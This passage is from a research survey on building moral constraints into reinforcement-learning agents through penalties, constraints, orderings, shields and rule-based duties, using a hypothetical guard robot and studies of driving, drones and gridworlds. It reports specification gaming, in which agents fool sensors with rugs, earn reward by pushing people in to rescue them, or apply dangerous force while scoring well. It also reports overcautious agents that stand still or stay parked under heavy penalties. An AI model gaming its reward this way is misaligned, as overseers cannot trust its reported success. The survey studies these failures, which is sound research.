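A limit of zero causes a different problem. The measured harm can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can never fall. *ReLOAD* (2023) describes the result as training that increasingly ignores the task reward. If the guard's doors were perfectly safe, $\lambda$ would stop just above 7.5. If they injured one person in a thousand, $\lambda$ would keep climbing, very slowly, until it passed 7000 and the robot stood still. An oversized penalty has the same effect, but here nobody chose one. Setting $d$ at 0.001 would avoid this, but the designer would have to write down that one injury per thousand encounters is acceptable.

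The multiplier's step size also matters. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the agent break the limit, and one that reacts too strongly makes it overcautious. But a step size seems easier to choose than a penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two on a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes. None of the penalties reached exactly 70%, while 15 of the step sizes did. The classifier that met the target with an adjusting multiplier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one whose fixed penalty came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked. A classifier is also much simpler to train than a guard.

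### Strict priorities

A designer who thinks no gain can justify an injury may want an ordering instead of a price or a quota. A lexicographic ordering compares options as a dictionary compares words. The first letter decides, and later letters matter only in a tie. With harm first and the task second, the guard prefers option $a$ to option $b$ if

$$H(a) < H(b), \quad \text{or} \quad H(a) = H(b) \text{ and } T(a) > T(b)$$

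Locking the doors and standing still both cause zero harm, so the robot chooses between them by task performance and locks the doors. It does this however valuable the vault is. It would still lock the doors if it got better at restraining people, whereas the same improvement would make a robot with a fixed weight of 8 start wrestling them.

Under strict priority, even a tiny difference in harm decides the choice. If the doors injure one person in a thousand, standing still ranks first, and the robot abandons the vault to avoid a 0.1% risk. A thresholded ordering softens this by treating every harm level up to some $d$ as equally good. With a threshold of 0.001, the robot locks the doors again. With a threshold of 0.1, striking and restraint are ruled out, the other three options tie on harm, and the robot pushes back because that does best on the task. Thresholding is a simple way to get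 the option that no weight selects, but the designer still has to choose both the order and the threshold.

Thresholds are harder to apply when a task has many steps. Standard learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which assumes that a run's value is the sum of the reward the agent has collected and the reward it still expects. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a non-linear rule, such as a threshold, breaks this assumption, so the agent has to add its running total to its estimates before it applies the rule. For example, a guard that has already hurt someone tonight has less of its allowance left, and it has to remember that to follow the threshold.

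### On average, or every night

A limit on expected harm applies to the average over episodes. Suppose an episode is a night in which ten intruders come one after another, and the designer will tolerate one injury per night.

| Policy | Intruders kept out | Average injuries | Nights with two or more injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lock the doors | 7.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time between restraint and locking | 7.75 | 1.00 | 26% |
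| Restrain until someone is hurt, then lock | 7.67 | 0.89 | 0% |

The coin-tossing robot meets the limit on average but exceeds it about one night in four. The third robot never exceeds it and catches only 0.08 fewer intruders per night on average.

The formal distinction is where the average is taken. Let $G$ be the pair of totals for one episode, task reward and moral reward, and let $u$ be the utility, a function that turns the pair into one number. The two criteria are

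$$\text{SER} = u(\mathbb{E}[G]), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the designer averages the totals over all nights and then scores the average, so a night without injuries can offset a night with several. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the designer scores each night and then averages the scores. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A designer therefore can't use a fixed penalty per injury to express a preference about how injuries are spread over nights.

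Singh and colleagues argue that ethical rules call for the second criterion, since good conduct in one episode doesn't undo a harm in another. Their utility for an episode with $v$ violations and a budget of $k$ is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R_{\text{task}} - \rho\, v$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch, close to 1 while $v$ is within the budget and close to 0 above it. The agent gets credit for the task only while the switch is on, and pays a charge $\rho$ for each violation. At every step the training reward is the change in $u$ since the step before, and the agent sees its running totals. In Craftax, agents trained this way kept to a budget of one kill in nearly every episode.

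This utility has two side effects for the guard robot. Once a second person is hurt, the robot loses the whole night's task credit and further successes earn almost nothing, so it has little reason to go on guarding the vault. The other side effect comes at the end of a quiet night. If $\rho$ is close to zero, nobody has been hurt, and the robot knows that the tenth intruder is the last, its best move is to strike. Striking raises its chance of success from 70% to 95%, and an unused injury allowance has no value in the morning. A charge above 1.25 points would make it restrain the last intruder instead, and one above 7.5 would make it lock the doors all night. An ordinary penalty changes the robot's behaviour at the same numbers, so the designer of a per-night budget still has to choose a weight.

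*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a harsher version by Sootla and colleagues, which puts the remaining budget $z$ into the agent's state and makes the reward minus infinity once $z$ is below zero. It is meant to keep the agent within the limit with probability one. After the first injury of the night, the guard could then use only options with no risk, and if the doors carry even a tiny risk, it would have to stand still.

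### Penalties that grow faster than the harm

The thresholds so far switch abruptly. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) look for something smoother. A maximin rule picks the option whose worst score, across all objectives, is highest. Their "soft" versions bend each objective's score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains of the same size. The version that did best in their tests is

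$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For the guard robot, one $x$ is its expected task points and the other is minus its chance of harm. Locking the doors then scores 2.08, pushing back and restraint both score about 2.03, and striking scores 0.63. A plain sum of the same numbers (a weighted sum with $w = 1$) would have made the robot strike. But if the designer records an injury that is sure to happen as −0.1 instead of −1, the robot strikes under the bent scores too. The designer still has to choose the units, though bending the scores changes which ones are safe.

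Another of their functions leaves the task score as it is and squares the moral one, so the guard's score is $T - (cH)^2$ with a scaling factor $c$. At $c = 6$, pushing back scores 7.14, restraint 7.06 and locking the doors 7, so the robot pushes people back. Squaring makes the step from a 10% to a 20% chance of harm lower the score three times as much as the step from 0 to 10%, which is enough for the robot to choose pushing back, the option in the dent. This only works if the robot squares the expected harm. If it squares the harm in each event, where an injury is 1 and no injury is 0, squaring changes neither value. Every injury then takes 36 points off the score, and the robot locks the doors.

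Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a thresholded ordering on four small grid puzzles. All the agents ended up about equally good but differed in how many mistakes they made while learning. In a task about carrying breakable bottles, the agent with the logarithmic function scored 5.4 and the thresholded agent 2.0 when the task reward was multiplied by 100. Multiplying the moral reward by 100 reversed the order, with the logarithmic agent at −4.3 and the thresholded agent at −0.2. The score used to rank the agents is itself a weighted sum, in which one moral unit is worth 10 to 50 task units, depending on the puzzle. Smith and colleagues also warn of "decision paralysis", in which an agent with enough objectives does nothing because every other action looks bad on at least one of them. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help at that point.

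### Shields

Policy shaping changes the agent's choice among actions directly, instead of changing its reward. The strictest form is a shield, a separate program that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses:

$$a = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{allowed}}} Q(a)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the agent's estimate of the task reward from action $a$. If the shield removes every option with any chance of harm, the guard locks the doors. If it allows a chance of up to 0.1, the guard pushes people back. For a single decision, a shield therefore gives the same results as a thresholded ordering, and the designer has to choose the same threshold.

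Singh and colleagues decided against shields because safety then depends on the machinery around the agent rather than on what the agent has learned. A guard that ranks its actions by the task alone will strike as soon as somebody switches the shield off, whereas one trained with a penalty has learned to prefer the doors. A shield does work from the first day of training, before a penalty has taught the agent anything, but it needs a list of what to block in each situation. Writing that list raises all the earlier difficulties of defining and detecting harm. Designers must also decide in advance what the agent does if the shield blocks every available action.

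### Is a penalty a price?

At a weight of 5, the guard restrains people because the extra 1.5 points of success outweigh the 1 point it expects to lose in penalties. It would treat a 1-point charge for electricity the same way. Critics of moral penalties think this misrepresents what a prohibition is. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018) that ethical, legal and safety requirements are competing objectives which a linear reward can't serve. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar complaint about machine learning in general, that a fixed penalty turns a requirement into something to trade off.

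Constrained training still puts a weight on violations, in the form of a multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation", and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) already treated that interpretation as the usual one. But people now argue about the limit instead of the weight. Suppose an engineer lowers the guard's penalty weight from 8 to 7. That looks like routine tuning, but it raises the injury rate from zero to one in five. To get the same behaviour from a constrained robot, the engineer would have to raise the limit from 0 to 0.2, and anyone reading the change would know what it meant. This is Ramirez and colleagues' most persuasive point, and it doesn't depend on any view about the nature of morality. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that an agent which meets a limit in training may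 still break it in use.

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that a large enough weight makes the robot behave the same way. The proof behind ethical embedding guarantees this. At a weight of 8, the guard robot locks the doors and behaves just as it does under a lexicographic ordering.

A weight that reproduces a strict ban for one list of options may fail to do so when the list changes. Ruling out an option with 71% success and one injury in ten thousand, for example, takes a weight above 1000. For any finite list some weight reproduces the ban, but no single weight works for every list. A strict ban violates continuity, the requirement that a small enough chance of something bad can always be outweighed. Bowling, Martin and colleagues conclude in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that maximising a single reward can capture only goals and purposes that meet certain implicit requirements.

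It is less clear whether this should embarrass the defenders. If the doors injure one person in a thousand, the robot with a weight of 8 still locks them, while the robot with the strict ban leaves the vault open. Few people who say that one must never injure an intruder would endorse the second robot, which suggests that their rule allows some risk of injury. If so, the disagreement is about how much risk to allow, and that is easier to see from a threshold than from a weight.

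### Units and reasons

A further objection is that task points and injuries have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, face this problem between moral theories. An agent that is unsure whether to follow theory 1 or theory 2 could maximise

$$R = C_1 W_1 + C_2 W_2$$

where each $C$ is the agent's credence in a theory (how likely it is to be right) and each $W$ is how that theory scores an action. But if someone rewrites one theory's scores in units a million times smaller, its numbers grow a millionfold and it takes over the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarian and rule-based theories share any scale that would settle the right units.

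They propose voting instead. In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend over an episode, and its votes are multiplied by its credence. This rules out compromise when there is only one decision, because the theory with slightly more credence puts all its votes on its preferred action and wins. In variance voting, the algorithm divides each theory's scores by how much they vary across the available actions. This allows compromises, but it has a flaw, which the guard example shows.

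If a designer gives equal credence to a view on which only the vault matters and a view on which only harm matters, the vault scores across the five options have a standard deviation of 3.36 and the harm scores one of 0.377. Their ratio amounts to a penalty weight of about 8.9, and the robot locks the doors. If the designer deletes "stand still", which neither view needs and the robot never chooses, the vault scores become much more alike, the implied weight drops to about 2.4, and the robot restrains people instead. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in a trolley problem when they added a "doomsday" action that no theory would ever recommend. The voting scheme removes the hand-chosen exchange rate, but the list of options then sets the rate, and a designer might not notice.

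They also mention the opposing view, that a common scale is difficult but not impossible to find. Researchers could ask experts for the values, or infer them from what the experts would do. An expert who would restrain the intruder but not strike puts the weight between 1.25 and 7.5, at least for this set of options. One who would lock the doors puts it above 7.5, and further questions about riskier doors and rarer injuries would narrow it down. If the expert keeps refusing whatever the loss to the task, they are applying a strict ban. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert say that any way of combining objectives requires setting some relative scale between them.

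The deepest objection is that reasons may not be mere numbers to add up. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise it in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, drawing on the branch of philosophy that studies what reasons, duties and values are. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the fact that somebody will be hurt, and reasons come in different kinds. Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that an agent's behaviour counts as moral only relative to a separate moral standard. They apply this to a Pac-Man agent that learned from demonstrations to leave the ghosts uneaten. Its learned reward mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, so it represented neither morality nor the game, and they see no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral.

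This is an objection to the guard's total score more than to its reward function. The total of 7 for locking the doors combines moral and task terms, but the designer wrote the harm feature $f_1$ as a separate term, and anyone can rank the options by it alone. By that term, locking the doors and standing still are morally best, and locking is better for the task. Knoks and Slavkovik describe nearly this arrangement, choosing the most effective policy among the moral ones, as the natural reading of an agent whose own goal always ranks last. They object to letting that goal rank higher, as a weight below the critical one does.

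Separate terms also allow a limited kind of explanation. At a weight of 8, the guard locks the doors, but without the harm term it would have struck. Its designers can therefore say that the risk of injury made the difference, which is better than the bare "it maximized the reward" that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise. This doesn't show that the robot itself acts for a reason. A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues says that any fixed way of combining objectives is arguably just a single objective with a complicated formula, but that keeping the scores separate lets people inspect them and change how they combine while the system is running.

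Knoks and Slavkovik also object to strict priorities. The recent version of ethical embedding for several values ranks them in one fixed order, whereas most philosophers think that the importance of a consideration depends on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in other circumstances the promise might matter more than the child's welfare. If the threat actor attacks a colleague, a guard that ranks "do not harm the threat actor" first won't even push the attacker away. If protecting the colleague ranks first instead, the guard will strike the attacker to reduce the colleague's risk by a fraction of a percent. A weighted sum handles this case better, provided the designer included the colleague's safety in it, because it can take into account how much is at stake on each side. The guard can then lock the doors when the colleague is in little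 danger and use force when the danger is great.

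## How designers choose the features and weights, and where they go wrong

Designers have to choose a number for every weight, limit, budget and threshold. Most pick one, train an agent, watch what it does, and change the number if they don't like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by this kind of trial and error. Few studies look at how people tune moral penalties, so much of the evidence comes from simulated cars and from toy tasks with no moral content.

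### Collision penalties in driving research

A penalty for crashing is probably the closest thing in wide use to a moral penalty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained cars by reinforcement learning. They reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. The eight teams that explained how they chose their numbers had all used trial and error.

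*ME* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on moral rewards for drones, gives the range of collision penalties as −10 to −1000, but the full list covers a wider range. Nine of the ten functions also allow a simple check of whether a car that stays parked gets a higher total than one that drives half its route and then crashes.

| Driving task | Points lost in a crash | Does staying parked score higher? |
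|---|---|---|
| Racing game | none | No |
| City driving, standard benchmark | 0.00002 at most | No |
| City driving with traffic lights | 1 | No |
| Roundabout | 10 | No |
| Highway | 10 | No |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | Yes |
| City driving with a motion planner | 50 | No |
| City driving with turn commands | 50 or 100 | No |
| Driving through a crowd | 500 or more, rising with speed | Yes |

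Seven of the nine formulas prefer the crash, though in the racing game that hardly matters.

A loss of 10 appears three times in the table, and its effect depends on the rest of the formula. Every tenth of a second, the roundabout car gains points equal to its speed in metres per second, so it gains more than 600 points over half the route and loses 10 for the crash. The intersection car gains 1 point for getting across and loses 0.01 every fifth of a second, so a loss of 10 outweighs anything else that can happen to it.

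Even the intersection formula is lenient. Knox and colleagues put its total at 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. Driving therefore scores better on average than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or once every 110 metres. The crowd formula, the strictest of the nine, allows a crash every kilometre. By the researchers' rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times as far between crashes. The intersection formula's crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000 to require even that driver's level of safety.

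The designers presumably didn't think a crash mattered as little as these numbers imply. A heavy penalty can teach a car that still drives badly to stop driving, which is the same problem the clumsy guard robot had. A designer who tunes the penalty by watching early training therefore tends to settle on one low enough that a bad driver keeps driving, which is far too low for a good driver. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a fraction of it and raising it as the car improves.

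Designers also make mistakes in choosing features. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function rewarded a style of driving as well as the outcomes the designers cared about. One formula penalises every lane change, even one that would give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the opposite problem, where a penalty that applies only on impact leaves a near miss with the same score as careful driving. Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed of the impact, which at least gives a reason for its size.

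### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people a reward-design problem much simpler than driving. An agent is on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function has four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

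The participants were mostly graduate students who had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

People tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, but 16 of the 30 final submissions failed to encode the task. With those 16, even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing for some placements of the food and water. Rigley and colleagues therefore overstate the designers' success when they cite 4.1 as the number of attempts experts needed to design an effective reward.

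One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This ranking of situations looks reasonable, but the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 a step and never eating. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A moral feature could easily have the same defect. If it gives a small reward for every step on which nobody is hurt, the agent can keep collecting that reward for as long as it avoids finishing the task.

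Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward function works with one way of learning but fails with another. They retrained agents on every reward function the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another that did much better with one of these algorithms. One of them had tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm but submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This is a harsh test, since participants only had to make their reward function work with the algorithm they chose.

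A larger computer experiment avoids that complaint. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the versions again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. A moral weight found by watching one agent may therefore reflect that agent's learning algorithm as much as it reflects the rule.

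These participants also had an advantage that the designer of a moral penalty lacks. They knew the researchers would count the steps without hunger, so they could tell whether a new set of numbers was an improvement.

### Help with the tuning

One way to replace the missing score is to ask somebody. A person with the relevant expertise watches pairs of runs and says which is better, and the designer checks whether the reward function ranks each pair the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Without ties, it is

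$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the formula and the person agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. They tested it on 11 practitioners, who had to choose between ready-made reward functions for the hungry agent. Seeing the coefficient raised the rate at which people picked a function that worked by 41%.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners had to choose eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. Everyone could see an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of video clips and the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip. Six people also saw the coefficient. They adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time.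 The five who didn't see it made 50 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad 20% of the time.

The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on very few people. With five participants, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are only possible if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. That is a sobering result for unaided tuning in its own right, since these were professionals with advanced degrees who made dozens of adjustments. (They couldn't train an agent during the session, which ordinary trial and error would have allowed.)

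Whether the coefficient would help with a moral weight depends on which pairs the person sees. In the 2025 paper's example, a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Anyone would agree with that order, so the formula gets a perfect score on those three outcomes. Yet under the same formula, a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is better than staying parked. The method lets people compare gambles like this one, and they would need to do so for a moral weight, because two weights can rank all the certain outcomes the same way and differ only in how much risk of harm they allow.

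Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that have a language model write several reward functions as code, train an agent on each, and then have the model revise the code based on the results. These rewards typically score far higher on benchmarks than the ones people write. As in hand design, most of the functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Of the 30 refinements the researchers tested, many of them proposed by other teams, only four clearly helped. These systems also need a measure of success to guide their search, so they can't supply one for a moral rule.

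### A scientific model in place of a guess

Rigley and colleagues propose replacing guesses with mathematical models in fields that already use such models for hard decisions. Ecologists, for instance, use population models when deciding whether to cull an invasive species. A drone that flies over wildlife could take its reward from the same kind of model, which would remove what the paper calls "the error-prone middle human".

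The researchers tested this on three simulated drone tasks, each with five grids of 20 by 20 squares and random start and end points. For every grid, a programmer wrote a reward by hand, ran the agent, adjusted the numbers and repeated this until there were five versions. The researchers compared these with a single reward from a model, for a total of 90 runs.

| Task | Hand-set values | Model | Result |
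|---|---|---|---|
| Drop aid over a disaster area | 10, 50 or 100 for a badly hit square; 0, 50 or 100 for arriving; −1 for other steps | Equations that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs | The model beat the hand-set average on total damage relieved in four grids of five, but some hand-set versions beat the model |
| Cross a game reserve | −10 or −50 for scaring animals away; 10, 50 or 100 for arriving; 0 or −1 for other steps | Equations for predator and prey numbers | The modelled agent disturbed no animals in any grid, and the hand-set agents often did |
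| Deliver a defibrillator | −1 or −10 for every 10 or 20 seconds of delay, or −1 for every step; 0 or 50 for arriving | A survival curve for cardiac arrest | The best hand-set versions matched the model |

In most of the grids, the results from hand-set rewards varied a good deal with the numbers the programmer chose. Those numbers don't matter much in the defibrillator task, because the drone can only choose a route. The patient's chance of survival after $t$ minutes is $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$, which drops from 55% at one minute to 21% at five. A flat penalty of 1 per step ignores the shape of that curve, but the shortest route is best under either formula.

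The wildlife result is the most relevant to moral penalties, because the hand-set agents disturbed animals even though their reward penalised it. The size of the penalty explains at least some of this behaviour. The first version of the reward took away 10 points for a disturbance and gave 100 for arriving, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the drone is 20 steps from its destination and there are animals halfway. A two-step detour delays the 100 points, which lowers their present value by 2.6. The disturbance penalty has a present value of 3.9, so the drone goes round. A four-step detour lowers the value of arriving by 4.6, so the drone flies straight through. The programmer got the best results with a penalty of 50 and only 10 points for arriving, which fits this arithmetic.

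The comparison favours the model in the disaster and defibrillator tasks, because the researchers scored the agents with the same equations that had supplied the modelled reward. Some hand-set agents still beat the model in the disaster task. One likely reason is that the researchers had shifted the modelled values below zero to stop the drone from circling over needy areas, so it lost points on every extra step. This bias is less of a concern in the wildlife task. One of its two scores was the change in animal numbers, which the hand-set penalty already measured, and the hand-set agents still did worse.

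One programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards, and the averages include that person's first attempts, which nobody would deploy. In the defibrillator task, the hand-set agents learned with a discount factor of 0.6 and the modelled agent with 0.9. Given the experiment with the hungry agent, that difference probably affected the results.

Modelled rewards still depend on choices that designers make by hand, including how much the mission counts against the moral concern. In the disaster task, Rigley and colleagues multiply predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs together, assuming that all three matter equally. In every task, they also add 50 points for arriving. This bonus is large compared with a survival rate that stays below 0.55, but tiny compared with the product of the disaster predictions, whose constant terms alone multiply to more than a trillion.

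For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, because governments already price small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Designers have no obvious model like this for a rule such as "do not harm the person who threatens you". They could get a weight by pricing injuries, but people who think the attacker has a right not to be harmed would be unlikely to accept that weight as reflecting their view.

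### Paying for rescues

A better weight doesn't help if the feature measures the wrong thing. The Craftax rule that used distance to judge force had this weakness, but agents had little reason to exploit it. Sometimes agents do have a reason, and they earn a high reward through behaviour the designer never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

In the bridge world of Dargasz, a reward for each rescue would leave a loophole of this kind, because the robot could push people into the river to pull them out. Knox and colleagues describe a test that detects such loopholes without any training. The designer writes down a run that contains the bad behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the total rewards of the two runs. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for pushing somebody in and gains 2 for pulling somebody out. It would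 score nearly 1 point more by pushing and then rescuing a person than by leaving them alone, so the reward function fails the test.

Dargasz gives the reward only when the last person leaves the water, which closes just part of the loophole. If someone is already in the river, a robot earns nothing extra by knocking in a second person on the way to the first. But if nobody is in the river, it could still gain reward by pushing one person in and pulling them out, unless the hand-set penalty for the push is larger than the hand-set reward for the rescue.

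### Taking the duties out of the reward

Dargasz would rather keep the robot's duties out of the reward function altogether. In the proposed architecture, a separate reasoning unit works out what the robot must do, and the ordinary reward covers only the delivery. Baum and colleagues give the formal version, which works as follows:

1. Labels on the current state record the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" or "someone is drowning".
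2. Rules connect facts to duties. If someone is on the bridge, wait. If someone is drowning, rescue them.
3. An order of priority settles conflicts. If the robot can't do both, the rescue comes first.
4. A shield removes every action that doesn't fit the resulting duties, and the robot chooses among the rest.

The robot starts without these rules and learns them from a moral judge. When it neglects a duty, the judge tells it what it should have done and why, and the robot adds the missing rule or priority. If two duties conflict and no priority applies, it picks one at random until the judge objects. Dargasz built a prototype with a simulated judge. In small bridge worlds, the prototype learned the rules and kept to the duties that followed from them.

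A rule has an advantage over a weighted sum because nobody has to decide how many late deliveries are as bad as one push. People also find it easier to give a correction with a reason, such as "you should have waited, because someone was on the bridge", than a number. And the robot can report which rule it followed.

The labels are moral features under another name, so somebody still has to define and detect them. Baum and colleagues also assume that the shield already knows, for every state, which actions begin to fulfil each duty, and they leave learning this to future work. Rules of this kind don't account for how likely a harm is, an objection that Dargasz discusses. The prototype learns how to carry out a rescue by reinforcement learning, from a reward that someone has to write, and the loophole can return there. When the robot is on its way to a drowning person and can't avoid someone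 on the bridge, the duty to rescue overrides the duty to wait. The shield then allows the push, and a reward for each rescue would give the robot an incentive to push.

### Dirt under a rug

The agents on the bridge never exploited the payment per rescue, because Dargasz anticipated the problem. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small world in which an agent does exploit its reward, then tried to fix the problem with a penalty.

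A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid that contains four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up patches and carry them to the bin one at a time, or it can cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the training reward depends on that count. Osei separately records the true reward, which is the number of patches that end up in the bin, and never shows it to the robot.

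Before any training, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, binned none of it, and scored 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum. The other binned an average of 3.6 patches and scored 23.9, so the sensor score barely distinguishes the two policies.

| | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading at the end | 23 | 23 |
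| Patches covered with a rug | 2 | 0 |
| Patches in the bin, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The penalty takes away 2 points each time the robot covers dirt, and 2 more if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei calls this a constraint, but the 2 is a fixed weight and no limit is enforced, so in the terms of the earlier sections it is an ordinary hand-set penalty. It removed the rug trick without lowering the sensor reading. (By Osei's other totals, the first robot dealt with two patches and the second with three, which would put the first robot's reading at 22. On either count the penalty cost nothing.)

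In this case, keeping the rule gives up almost no reward, because the agent could already earn nearly the same score by binning the dirt instead of covering it. Binning was only harder to find, since it takes a long chain of actions that random exploration rarely completes, while covering takes a single action.

The penalty's own contribution is hard to judge because Osei also gave the second robot 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, and trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier attempt, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true performance then fell back towards the first robot's. So the demonstrations seem to account for much of the improvement. The result also comes from a single layout, and two of the four patches never reached the bin.

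The more interesting part is a small proof. By the end of an episode, each patch that the robot has dealt with is under a rug, in the bin, or still on board. The sensor counts all of these as progress, the true reward counts the second, and the penalised events are the other two. Therefore

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{patches binned} + \text{penalised events}$$

holds exactly in every episode. For the second robot this reads 3 = 2 + 1, which incidentally shows that it ended its run with one patch still on board, although Osei describes its behaviour as free of this fault. If a designer capped the penalised events at $K$, the number of patches binned could never fall more than $K$ short of the sensor gain.

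Few moral features will have a guarantee like this, because it requires knowing every way to fool the sensor. Osei knew them because the world contains only those two. In most settings, somebody has to notice a trick before it can be ruled out, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that watching the agent isn't always enough to notice it. In one of its tasks, a care robot has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that scored well on the benchmark's standard reward at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

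Contact force is hard to see on video. Two of the researchers watched clips of trained agents and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at only 0.36 in the care tasks, compared with 0.78 in simple robot-arm tasks. A language model judging the same clips would probably do no better unless it also received the force readings. The care benchmark includes a second reward for what the patient would prefer, and the scratching policy scored poorly on it.

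## Experiments in simulated worlds with hand-set penalties

In a simulated world, researchers can directly measure how much task performance an agent loses by following a moral rule. They train the same kind of agent with and without the rule and compare the scores. In two early experiments, the agent learned its rule from examples of good behaviour. Programs that followed rules written by the researchers produced these examples, so both experiments relied indirectly on a hand-written rule.

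### Babies and cats

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) put a robot in a ten-by-ten room with milk in the far corner. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every step that doesn't reach it. There are 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet, but neither changes the task reward.

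Their method, ethics shaping, compares the robot's policy with a record of how people behave and adds a term $H$ to the reward:

$$H = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if people almost never take the action and the robot favours it more} \\ +c_p D & \text{if people usually take the action and the robot favours it less} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the robot's action probabilities move away from people's. The designer doesn't have to list moral rules, but still has to choose the scales $c_n$ and $c_p$ and decide what counts as "almost never" and "usually". Wu and Lin report results for the scales that worked best.

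The people in the record were also simulated, by a program that moved around the room at random, except that 95% of the time it avoided quiet babies and comforted any crying baby next to it. The robot trained on this record hurt fewer babies and comforted more of them than one trained on the task reward alone, and it learned the way to the milk about as fast. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because reinforcement learning let it plan a route past several of them.

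The rule barely lowers the robot's score here because there are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, and the robot loses no points by choosing one that follows the rule.

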